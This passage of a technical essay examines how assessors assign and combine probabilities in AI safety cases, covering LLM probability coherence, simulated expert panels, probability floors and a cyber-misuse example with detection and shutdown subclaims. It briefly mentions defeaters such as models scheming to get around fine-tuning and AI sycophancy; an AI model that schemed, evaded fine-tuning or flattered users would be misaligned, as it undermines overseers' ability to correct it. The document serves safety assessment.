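| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.5% | 0.115 | 0.123 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5.8% | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.1% | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.1% | 0.255 | 0.371 | 0.73 |
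| GLM 5.3 | 5.8% | 0.260 | 0.265 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models gave answers that were inconsistent by less than 2 percentage points on average. The choice of limits made little difference for six of the seven models, but Gemini's mean residual rose from 0.255 to 0.371, which moved it from just ahead of GLM to well behind it. This is because the residual for a direct answer of 0 depends on the limit. If the model's other answers imply 0.05, for example, the residual is 1.65 with a limit of 0.01 and 3.96 with a limit of 0.001. Five changes of that size among 90 problems would account for Gemini's whole increase. With no limit, a single such answer would make the average infinite.

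Some answers of exactly 0 or 1 are correct, so the share of such answers doesn't measure overconfidence. If a claim requires all its sub-claims to be true, its probability given that one of them is false is exactly 0. Potash also kept the true values of P(X) and P(z) between 0.1 and 0.9, so his study doesn't show how models handle rare events.

A large residual is still a useful warning. Within every model, the answers that fitted badly with the others tended to be further from the truth, and the most incoherent ones had two to five times the error of the coherent ones. An assessor could run this check on a real safety case, where nobody knows the true answer, but she couldn't use it to work out which number to change. When Gemini's answers conflicted, its direct answer was usually the less accurate one, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the figure built from the parts was usually less accurate.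 Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent.

Asking the same question several times helps with some models. Potash worded each of 60 problems in three ways to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several of its answers would remove much of the inconsistency. A larger part of Gemini's residuals persisted across wordings.

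Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for contradictions in models' probabilities by building sets of bets that would together lose a model money whatever happened, if it accepted its own probabilities as fair prices. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could usually build such a set in more than half of their scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, they succeeded in 10% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 30 with Gemma 4. A model that can see its earlier answers can keep to them, whether or not they were right. An assessor can therefore get more consistent numbers by using one conversation, but should use several to find out whether the numbers deserve trust.

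### A panel of simulated experts

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had changed little from round to round. An estimate can be stable and still be wrong, so this weighting may not make the average more accurate.

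Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the Metaculus community's. They were also better calibrated on these questions: the stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Barrett and colleagues took this as preliminary support for the method. They consider the comparison unfair to the panel, because the human forecasters could use news from months after that date.

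Good calibration is weaker support for a panel's near-zero estimates than it sounds. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast can be calibrated and still uninformative. If 35 of the 100 questions resolved "yes", a panel that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one question from another. If a panel avoids extreme forecasts, its record also provides little evidence about whether its extreme forecasts would be reliable.

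Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the published cyber misuse template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down (67%) and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

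The panel gave oddly similar probabilities to very different defeaters, perhaps partly because of the wording. One defeater is that serious attacks *may* stay undisclosed, which is certainly true, so it isn't clear what event the 69% refers to. Yet the figures could have a large effect on a safety case. If the eight defeaters were independent, the probability that none of them holds would be about 0.03%, although none of the panel's estimates was near zero.

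The small spread between runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Assigning a copy the role of economist may change its vocabulary more than its knowledge. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 50 members is about as accurate as averaging two independent experts.

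Using different models helps less than one might hope. Li and colleagues found that their six models' squared errors on the same events after the training cutoff had an average correlation of 0.62. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions and didn't beat the betting market, though they differed sharply in calibration.

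GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, several generations behind the models Potash tested. A newer model would probably know more about cyberattacks, but its probabilities might be no better. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement from older to newer Claude versions, and in one pair the newer version was slightly worse.

Language models may be more useful for finding doubts than for putting numbers on them. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. The models found some real problems, but they also invented some and made comments too general to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

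### How good are people at the extremes?

Very small probabilities are hard to check. A perfectly calibrated expert who assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of a thousand claims should expect one of them to be true. Three hundred such claims would probably all be false, and the same would hold if the correct probability were 0.01%. No assessor of frontier AI safety cases has a forecasting record of that size.

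Prediction markets offer many more resolved forecasts, at least in principle. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) analyzes 178 contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, 160 of them priced at or below 55 cents on the dollar. The prices implied that 60 of these 160 events would happen, and 50 did. This fits a bias long known from racetracks, where bettors pay too much for long shots. Such a bias would make low estimates too high, whereas an overconfident assessor's would be too low. But according to the paper, 178 contracts are too few to establish the bias, and the average price in this group was about 38 cents, far from zero.

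Prices close to 0 or 1 can also misrepresent what traders believe. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) shows that traders want a discount for tying up their money until a contract pays out. If they will pay only 97 cents now for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar next year, the opposite contract can cost 3 cents even though everybody regards the event it bets on as impossible. An analyst has to estimate the discount before inferring traders' beliefs from the price.

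Unlike traders, developers who write safety cases want to show that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues warn that this makes them likely to look for evidence in favour and to be too sure of it. They recommend outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws, and cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The developers' bias is a reason to have somebody else question a near-zero doubt, but it doesn't show what number should replace it.

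### Does an unprecedented catastrophe have one correct probability?

We have assumed so far that a small probability can be right or wrong and that better evidence would bring assessors closer together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this fails for events such as human extinction caused by AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value given the evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers agree on how asteroids move and every new observation narrows the estimate.

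According to the essay, AI catastrophe is different because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety fit the record so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. A common way to choose a prior is to favour theories with short descriptions, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description. But the length of a description depends on the language, and a concept that is basic in one framework may need a long explanation in another.

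Two assessors can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach very different probabilities if they describe theories in different languages. Suppose that one group of theories gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.5 and another group gives it 0.001. If the first assessor's language describes both groups equally briefly, each group gets half the weight, and the overall probability is 25%. If the second assessor's language needs 10 more bits to describe the 0.5 group, that group gets 1/1,024 of the other group's weight, and the overall probability is 0.15%.

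According to the essay, assessors may still disagree after seeing more evidence. If a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one assessor may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while another may expect the discovery to prompt regulation that lowers the risk.

The two assessors may also be thinking of different events. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions, some based on human extinction and others on a loss of value, and a future can count as a catastrophe under one but not another. The essay adds a mathematical difficulty with definitions such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential". Any simulation has to stop at some point, and humanity might recover later, so any program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes must misclassify some.

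One objection is that a sensible assessor averages over many theories, most of them moderate, so no single description matters much. The essay replies that changing the language changes the weight of whole groups of theories at once, including the moderate ones. This can happen, but only between frameworks that are very hard to translate into each other. The essay proves that the disagreement can't exceed a limit set by how hard the translation is, but it doesn't measure that difficulty for any actual pair of views.

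A stronger objection is that the evidence does distinguish between theories. Physicists can predict what would happen if a moon struck a planet without having seen it happen, and people who disagree about AI argue about algorithms, economics and politics, all of which they can study. The essay answers that physicists agree on the mechanism of an impact, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The essay assumes that it is and works out the consequences. That assumption seems too pessimistic for at least some theories, because a theory on which models scheme and a theory on which they don't should predict different results in a well-designed test.

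The essay's remedy is for people with rival views to agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on which way it should move their estimates. Safety cases can do this by specifying what test result would refute a subclaim. The essay's argument has little force against claims about email filters, where everyone agrees on what a leak is and a test can find one. It applies mainly to top claims about unprecedented catastrophes. An assessor who reports 0.15% for such a claim should also report the assumptions that make her estimate differ from that of a colleague who says 25%.

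A low estimate can be reasonable even if it depends on assumptions. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster a probability of at least 1% or 5% merely because smaller disasters have happened. Such a minimum is also an estimate, so it needs justification too.

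## How do probability floors work, and how is the value chosen?

An assessor with a floor of 0.001 writes 0.001 where she would otherwise write 0, and she usually sets a matching ceiling of 0.999. Any floor above zero removes the zero veto and satisfies Cromwell's rule. The value still matters, because floors of 1% and 0.0001% can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

### Clipping, mixing and pseudo-counts

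The filter missed none of the 5,000 planted records, so its observed miss rate is 0. The simplest way to turn that 0 into a positive number is hard clipping, which moves any estimate outside a chosen range to the nearest end of the range:

p′ = max(ε, min(1 − ε, p)).

With ε = 0.001, an estimate of 0 becomes 0.001, and anything between 0.001 and 0.999 stays as it was.

Mixing averages the estimate with a value q that stands for knowing nothing about the question, often 0.5:

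p′ = (1 − λ)p + λq.

The weight λ can be read as the chance that the reasoning behind p is worthless. With q = 0.5 and λ = 0.002, the smallest possible result is again 0.001.

Pseudo-counts change the counts behind the estimate. If an event happened k times in n trials, the analyst adds a imaginary trials in which it happened and b in which it didn't:

p′ = (k + a)/(n + a + b).

With a = b = 1, no misses in 5,000 trials gives an estimated miss probability of 1/5,002, or about 0.02%. The table applies the same settings to a few other test results.

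| Test result | Observed rate | Clipping | Mixing | Pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 5,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 miss in 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 0 misses in 20 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 2 misses in 20 | 10% | 10% | 10.1% | 13.6% |

Clipping gives a filter that missed one record the same score as a filter that missed none. Mixing keeps the two in order but slightly changes every other estimate. Neither method accounts for the size of the test, which matters more here than the choice between them. If the filter missed 1 record in 1,000, it would get through 5,000 records without a miss less than 1% of the time, so a floor of 0.1% is too high after a clean test of that length. The same floor is probably too low after a test of only 20 records.

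Adding pseudo-counts is a form of mixing in which the weight shrinks as the number of trials grows. With a = b = 1, it is the same as mixing with q = 0.5 and λ = 2/(n + 2), so the weight is 9% after 20 trials and 0.04% after 5,000.

### Estimating a rate from zero events

The version with a = b = 1 goes back to Laplace. It gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials with no misses. It assumes that every miss rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test. After the n trials, the plausibility of a rate r is proportional to (1 − r)ⁿ, and the estimate is the average rate, weighted by plausibility.

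The rule of thumb for a 95% upper limit, 3/n, answers a different question: how high would the miss rate have to be for a clean test to be a 5% fluke? The answer is the r that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so nr ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n. For 5,000 records the limit is 0.06%, three times Laplace's estimate.

The two figures are consistent. On Laplace's assumption, the clean test implies an average miss rate of 0.02%, with a 50% chance that the true rate is below 0.014% and a 95% chance that it is below 0.06%. The average gives the expected number of leaks, which is about 20 a day if the assistant puts 100,000 records a day into drafts. Someone who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 record in 10,000 should use the 95% limit instead, and would need to test 30,000 records without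 a miss.

An assessor multiplying probabilities should normally use averages rather than upper limits. Suppose two independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests without a failure. Laplace's estimate gives an average failure probability of 1/102 for each, so the probability of both failing together is 1/102 × 1/102, or about 1 in 10,400. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 3% × 3%, or about 1 in 1,100, but this assumes that both safeguards passed their tests by luck.

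Both formulas concern the rate at which the filter misses records, but the company's subclaim is that the filter strips records from *every* email. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that a filter that has passed n trials without a miss will also pass the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For a single day's 100,000 records, that is 4.8%. The probability shrinks towards zero as more days are included, whatever the value of n, so no number of clean tests could make the assessor confident that the filter never misses.

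This happens because spreading plausibility evenly over all the rates gives a rate of exactly zero no probability. This zero is unstated, like the one Lindley found in the scientist's model of coin tosses. An assessor who thinks the filter might be perfect has to assign that possibility its own probability. If she starts it at 50% and applies Laplace's assumption to the rest, 5,000 clean records raise it to 99.98%. So after the same test, the probability that the filter is perfect could be 0 or nearly 1, depending on an assumption that doesn't appear in the formula 1/(n + 2).

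### Leaving out the undefined cases

Some researchers avoid floors by discarding the cases that need one. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily with the user. They asked models how probable an outcome X was, how probable some evidence E was with X and without it, and how probable X was given E. Then they used Bayes' theorem to work out what the last answer should have been:

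P(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))].

If a model gives E a probability of 0 both with X and without it, the posterior probability of X given E is 0/0, which is undefined. Atwell and colleagues removed these cases, 6.3% of the calculated posteriors, "rather than performing epsilon clipping".

There is a good argument for doing that. Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 1, and assigns E a probability of 0 if X is true and 50% if X is false. If E is then observed, the probability of X is also 0/0. Replacing the 0 with a small ε and the 1 with 1 − ε gives about 67%, whatever ε is. But a floor of 0.01 for the likelihood and a ceiling of 0.999 for the prior give 95%, while 0.001 and 0.99 give 17%. The result depends only on the relative size of two invented numbers: the floor and the gap between the ceiling and 1.

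The argument against discarding these cases is that they aren't a random sample. They are the ones in which the model contradicted itself most plainly, so leaving them out could make the model look more accurate than it is. Atwell and colleagues reported the share they discarded, so readers can roughly estimate the possible effect. When they asked for probabilities directly, the models' root-mean-square error averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the missing 6.3% included, it could have been anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.39.

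A larger share of the calculated posteriors, 16.7%, were defined but degenerate, meaning concentrated on a single answer such as 0 or 1. This fell to 4.9% after Atwell and colleagues calibrated the priors by adjusting them to fit how often the outcomes occurred. Calibration can therefore prevent some of the extreme probabilities that a floor would prevent, using numbers that come from data, but it doesn't help when the likelihood itself is 0.

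Leaving a subclaim out of a safety case's probability calculation is risky because dropping a factor from a product has the same effect as setting it to 1. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.9 to the subclaim about the filter and 0.9 to the one about the code reviewer, but has no usable figure for the one about the internet connection. Leaving out the third gives 0.81, the most favourable answer possible, while putting in 0.5 gives 0.405.

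*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that fills such gaps with 0.5. The system averages five forecasts per question, and if one attempt fails, for example because the network times out, 0.5 takes its place. Although 0.5 is zero in log-odds, including it still pulls the average toward zero. If the other four forecasts are 95%, the result falls to about 91% when averaging log-odds and 86% when averaging probabilities. Leaving out the failed attempt would have kept the forecast at 95%, which seems better here because a network failure has nothing to do with the question. But when an assessor can't put a number on a subclaim, her difficulty may well be a sign that something is wrong.

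### How a floor changes the eleven-item example

The example with ten items of evidence in favour of the filter and one strongly against it shows how much a floor can change the final probability. With the eleventh likelihood ratio at 0.000001, the final probability was about 5.6%. A floor of 0.0001 under that ratio raises the probability to 85.5%, and a floor of 0.01 raises it to 99.8%.

Suppose the company will only deploy the assistant if the probability that the filter works is at least 95%, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. The first ten items give odds of 59,049 to 1, so the eleventh ratio must be at least 19/59,049, or about 0.00032. If the floor is higher than that, the filter meets the threshold whatever the eleventh item is, so the assessor who set the floor decided the outcome before seeing the evidence.

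The result also depends on where in the calculation the floor is applied. If the eleventh ratio is exactly 0, a floor of 0.01 on that ratio gives a final probability of 99.8%, while the same floor on the final probability gives 1%.

The same problem affects products of probabilities. If two independent safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the probability that both fail is 0.000002. Applying a floor of 0.01 to each probability before multiplying gives 0.0001, while applying it only to the product gives 0.01, a hundred times as much. Anyone who reports a floor should therefore say what it applies to.

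A floor on a probability of harm is cautious, but a floor that limits evidence against a safety claim favours the developer. In the example, the floor limits the one item that counts heavily against the filter and doesn't affect the ten that count mildly for it. If those ten overlap, as ten tests by one team might, their combined ratio is also too high, and the floor weakens the evidence that might have outweighed that error.

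### Floors in use

Most floors in published research exist to keep a formula usable. In *Partial Information Framework* (2015), Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling forecasts, some of which use log-odds. They changed forecasts of 0 to 0.001 and forecasts of 1 to 0.999 so that no log-odds would be infinite. The floor was well worth having because averaging the log-odds, which a single 0 would have made unusable, proved more accurate than the average probability, the median or a similar average on the probit scale.

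The size of the floor still affects individual answers. If four assessors give 0.9 and a fifth gives 0, this method pools their estimates to 70% with a floor of 0.01, 59% with a floor of 0.001, and 27% with a floor of one in a million.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses a much higher value. It clips the average forecast of a group of AI models to between 0.05 and 0.95, partly to match the system that supplied the forecasts and partly to keep the log score finite. The log score penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if she gave it 0. A 5% floor is tolerable for the paper's 113 test questions, such as whether Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing within a few months. The conclusions stayed the same without clipping and with a larger ε.

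Forecasting platforms can limit the probabilities that users enter. One commentator on a forecasting project recalled that nobody could enter less than 0.5% or more than 99.5%, and thought this had reduced the damage to people's scores when a freak event happened. The size of the reduction depends on the scoring rule. When an event happens, a log score gives a penalty of 5.3 to a forecast of 0.5% and 13.8 to a forecast of one in a million. A Brier score penalizes the two forecasts almost equally, so the limit hardly helps.

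The constant can also determine a reported result. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that language models endorse in general terms with the ones they follow in specific scenarios. One of its measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divides by the probability that a model endorses a principle, so the paper adds 0.001 to that probability to avoid dividing by zero. It reports one divergence of exactly 3.000 for GPT-4.1. The formula gives that number when a model never endorses a principle but always follows it, because the base-10 logarithm of 1/0.001 is 3. The constant probably produced the figure, in which case 0.0001 would have made it 4.

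Gu and colleagues asked each general question in only 11 wordings. If a model endorses a principle in none of the 11, Laplace's estimate of the probability of endorsement is 1/13, or 7.7%, and the base-10 logarithm of 13 is 1.1. The largest divergence in their results may therefore be due more to the choice of 0.001 than to GPT-4.1's answers. Potash's comparison of seven models had a milder version of this problem, because one model's rank depended on the clipping limit.

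Few AI safety cases put a probability on every subclaim, so they offer little precedent for choosing a floor. Barrett and colleagues used formulas that set no minimum for individual claims. When they added up the doubts in their example and got a negative confidence, they rounded it up to 0. That 0 is a lower limit on confidence and means only that the method guarantees nothing. An analyst who later multiplied by it as if it were an estimate would bring back the zero veto, because the whole product would be 0.

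Barrett and colleagues used pseudo-counts when testing their simulated experts. They put a range around each of the panel's probabilities by treating it as if it rested on 10 observations. With a uniform prior, a panel estimate of 0 would get a 95% range that reaches up to about 28%. This is a frank way to present an estimate that no real observations support, although the 10 is a choice, just as 0.001 is.

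None of these values comes from measuring how often events happen after someone assigns them a probability of 0. That is harmless if the constant is only there to keep a logarithm finite and changing it doesn't alter the conclusions. But a safety case that takes 0.001 or 0.05 from this literature is using a convention that isn't based on evidence about AI systems.

### Side effects

Clipping can stop a set of probabilities from adding up to 1 when there are more than two options. With only a claim and its negation, the total stays at 1 because a floor of ε under one is a ceiling of 1 − ε over the other. But suppose an assessor is certain which of 100 possible faults caused a leak. With ε = 0.01, the favoured fault gets 0.99 and each of the other 99 gets 0.01, for a total of 1.98. Rescaling the total to 1 reduces the favoured fault to 0.5 and pushes the others below the floor again. Mixing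 the assessor's probabilities with an even spread over the 100 faults keeps the total at 1. If the even spread has a weight of 0.01, the favoured fault gets 0.9901 and each of the others gets 0.0001.

A more serious problem for safety cases is that floors add up. Suppose analysts list 40 independent pathways by which the assistant could cause serious harm in a year, and each really has a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one of them leads to harm is 0.004%. With a floor of 1% under each pathway, it becomes

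1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%.

If the analysts had described the same dangers as 10 broader pathways, the floors would have produced a combined probability of 9.6%. The more careful list makes the same system look over three times as dangerous. One remedy is to choose a floor for the whole list and divide it equally among the pathways. With 40 pathways, a total of 1% gives each a floor of 0.025%, and the combined probability stays at about 1% however finely the analysts split the list.

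A 1% floor also overstates a genuine one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, making it look the same as a 1% risk. If either event would cost the company $10 million, the expected losses are $10 and $100,000, but after clipping both appear to be $100,000. The company might then spend as much on preventing the one-in-a-million event as the 1% event.

### Choosing the value

If someone has tested the claim repeatedly, the number of trials is the best guide to the floor. The floor falls as evidence accumulates, and a critic can check the count. For the filter, this gives a floor of 1/5,002, or 3/5,000 for a cautious reader. The method works only for claims that can be tested in repeated trials, and only for conditions like those in the test. It gives no floor for the claim that the assistant has no internet connection of its own, because that is a single fact about the system's setup.

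For a claim like that, the assessor can use the error rate of her past zeros in place of a test, but a short record supports only a high floor. Suppose she has assigned 0 to 50 past claims, all of which turned out to be false. Laplace's estimate of her error rate is 1/52, or about 2%, and the upper limit is 6%. She would need about a thousand resolved claims to justify a floor of one in a thousand. The past claims should also resemble the new one. For example, a language model's error rate on general-knowledge questions may be a poor guide to its error rate on network security.

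Often neither kind of evidence exists, and the assessor has to choose arbitrarily between floors such as 0.01 and 0.0001. It is better to repeat the calculation with several floors and report all the results. If the verdict is the same from 0.000001 to 0.01, the assessor doesn't need to decide which floor is right. If the verdict changes, she can report the floor at which it does.

In the eleven-item example, that value was a ratio of about 0.00032. Suppose the eleventh item is an engineer's report of a leak in the log, and a faulty filter would lead to such a report half the time. The filter then passes the company's 95% threshold only if a working filter would lead to the same report at least once in about 6,200 checks, because the engineer misread the log. The company can investigate this by counting the false alarms in its old logs.

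## What happens to confidence when many subclaims must all be true?

Suppose a step in a safety case needs ten subclaims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. Her confidence that all ten are true could reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how much her doubts overlap. The product rule, which multiplies the ten confidences, gives 60%. The sum of doubts, which subtracts all ten 5% doubts from 100%, gives 50%.

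### The product rule

The probability that two claims are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

This formula is exact, and it extends to any number of claims if the assessor estimates each one assuming that all the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If the claims are independent, P(B | A) is the same as P(B), and the assessor can simply multiply her separate confidences. With c₁ to cₙ standing for her confidence in the subclaims and the sideclaim, the product rule is

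confidence in parent claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, defend multiplying the probabilities of subclaims even when the subclaims aren't independent. They argue that all the claims in a sound case must be true, so an assessor who judges one subclaim implicitly assumes the others, and her probability is already conditional on them. This may be true of a careful assessor who can see the whole argument. But a form with the question "How likely is it that the code reviewer works?" doesn't include an instruction to assume that the email filter works too.

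The assessor also needs to know that the step is a conjunction, and some diagrams don't show this. Goal Structuring Notation is a widely used way of drawing these arguments. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that the notation leaves experts to judge whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one, and whether the supports depend on each other.

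### The sum of doubts

A conjunction is false if at least one of its parts is false. For two claims,

P(A false or B false) = P(A false) + P(B false) − P(both false).

The last term can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the total doubt larger. The same holds for any number of claims. If d₁ to dₙ are the separate doubts, then

doubt in parent claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

Since each doubt is 1 minus a confidence, this is the same as

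confidence in parent claim ≥ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1).

If the right-hand side is negative, it rounds up to 0. Mathematicians know this limit as the Fréchet lower bound for an intersection.

If ten subclaims each have a 5% chance of being false, the confidence that all ten are true can't be lower than 50%. If a line one metre long represents all the possible situations, each subclaim is false along 5 cm of it. Those ten parts cover at most 50 cm, which happens when none of them overlap. If they all overlap completely, they cover only 5 cm, and the confidence is 95%.

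This derivation does not require the failures to be independent. Barrett and colleagues wrongly list independence among the assumptions of both rules, and they write that the doubt in the parent claim equals the sum of the separate doubts when the failures are independent. The two are equal when the failures are mutually *exclusive*, meaning that no two can happen together. If two independent claims each have a doubt of 0.1, the chance that at least one is false is 0.19 rather than 0.2, because the sum double-counts the 1% chance that both are false. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby correctly describe the sum of doubts as making "no dependency assumptions".

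The mistake could lead an assessor to reject the sum of doubts when she doesn't know how her subclaims depend on each other, which is when she needs it. The product of their probabilities may then be too high or too low, but one minus the sum of doubts is still a valid lower limit on her confidence that they are all true.

### How dependence changes the answer

At one extreme, an assessor can be as confident that two subclaims are both true as she is in each one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention software that keeps its tasks from interfering with each other by separating them in time and in memory. The two separations are the subject of different claims, but the same operating-system kernel may enforce both. If only a faulty kernel could break either separation, and the assessor is 90% confident in the kernel and therefore in each claim, she should also be 90% confident that both claims are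 true.

Now suppose that the company's email filter has a single sensitivity setting. One subclaim is that the setting is high enough to stop records from slipping through, and another is that it's low enough to let ordinary emails through. The setting can't be both too low and too high, so the doubts about the two subclaims add up, leaving 80% confidence that both are true.

| How the two doubts are related | Confidence that both claims are true |
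|---|---|
| Same cause (kernel) | 90% |
| Independent | 81% |
| Never occur together (sensitivity setting) | 80% |

The product is close to the bottom of the possible range. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless called it "aggressive" in 2022, and expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the product and the sum of doubts. The kernel example is a clear exception. Subclaims about one system often rely on the same team, tools and components, so I expect the product to be too low more often than too high.

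This applies only to claims that must all be true. When harm requires several safeguards to fail together, a shared cause of failure makes harm more likely than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Separate evidence for each claim doesn't make the claims statistically independent. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the evidence behind them doesn't overlap, and they note that this differs from statistical independence. Two engineers could run separate tests of the time separation and the memory separation, and a single fault in the kernel could still make both claims false.

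### A worked example from cyber misuse

The fragment that Barrett and colleagues put numbers on concerns a new type of cyberattack that uses an AI system. Its parent claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect the attack and take the system offline. The deadline matters because another part of the argument claims that such an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. Three subclaims divide up the time:

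- Detection: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- Removal: the developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

The sideclaim is that these activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also has its own evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence. For the subclaim about removal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure, and the sideclaim is that the test represents real conditions.

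Barrett and colleagues chose the following probabilities purely for illustration. The last two columns combine each pair by the two rules.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The sideclaim about delays has a confidence of 0.8, so the product rule gives

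0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.174.

Barrett and colleagues report the product of the confidences in the seven subclaims as 0.2 in one place and 0.17 in another. The corresponding doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting this sum from 1 gives a sum-of-doubts estimate of −0.5 for overall confidence, which is set to 0 because a probability can't be negative.

Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and reported a product of 21.772%. They multiplied only the three subclaims, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.217728, and left out the sideclaim about delays. Including its 0.8 brings the figure back to 17.4%. The inputs are made-up numbers with one decimal place, so reporting five digits overstates the precision of the result.

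Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that the product is exact here, whether or not the subclaims are independent. The time allowed for revision is counted from when the attack is detected, so 0.81 is already conditional on detection. Removal likewise follows revision. On this reading, the three numbers are the conditional probabilities in the exact formula. Barrett and colleagues, however, treated the subclaims as independent and then warned that they might not be, because the same budget and team could affect all three. Whether the product is exact therefore depends on what an assessor means by 0.81. If she hasn't assumed successful detection, the seven numbers alone are consistent with any confidence from 0 to 60%.

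Even an exact probability for the conjunction can be too low for the parent claim. Suppose the developer detects an attack in half a day, revises the safety case in three days and takes two days to remove the system. The removal subclaim is false, but the whole process has taken five and a half days and the parent claim is true. An assessor can allow for this by adding a term:

P(parent) = P(all true) + P(not all true) × P(parent | not all true).

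If she thinks the developer would still meet the seven-day deadline in 30% of the cases where some part of the argument fails, her confidence in the parent claim is 0.174 + 0.826 × 0.3, or about 42%. The 30% is invented, but timing practice runs could help the developer estimate the real figure.

The product is more useful than the sum of doubts for comparing repairs. Two defeaters in the fragment are that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and that managers under pressure to keep a system online have ignored shutdown procedures. Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting the first would raise the probability for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting the second would raise the probability for removal from 0.8 to 0.9. The total would rise from 17% to 25% in the first case and to 20% in the second. The confidence calculated from the sum of doubts stays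 at 0 either way, because the doubts still add up to more than 1, so it can't be used to choose between the repairs unless the analyst keeps the negative numbers.

### How confident must each part be?

Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards. If the developer wants 95% confidence in the parent claim and gives all seven components the same confidence p, the two rules require

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

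and

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929.

Each component needs a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about frontier AI, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. By Laplace's formula from the previous section, an assessor could justify that much confidence in a claim only after nearly 140 similar claims had all turned out to be true.

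If total doubt is limited to 5%, seven components with equal shares can have about 0.7% each. If one component has 3%, the other six have 2% left between them and need an average confidence of 99.67%. If one has the whole 5%, the others have to be certain.

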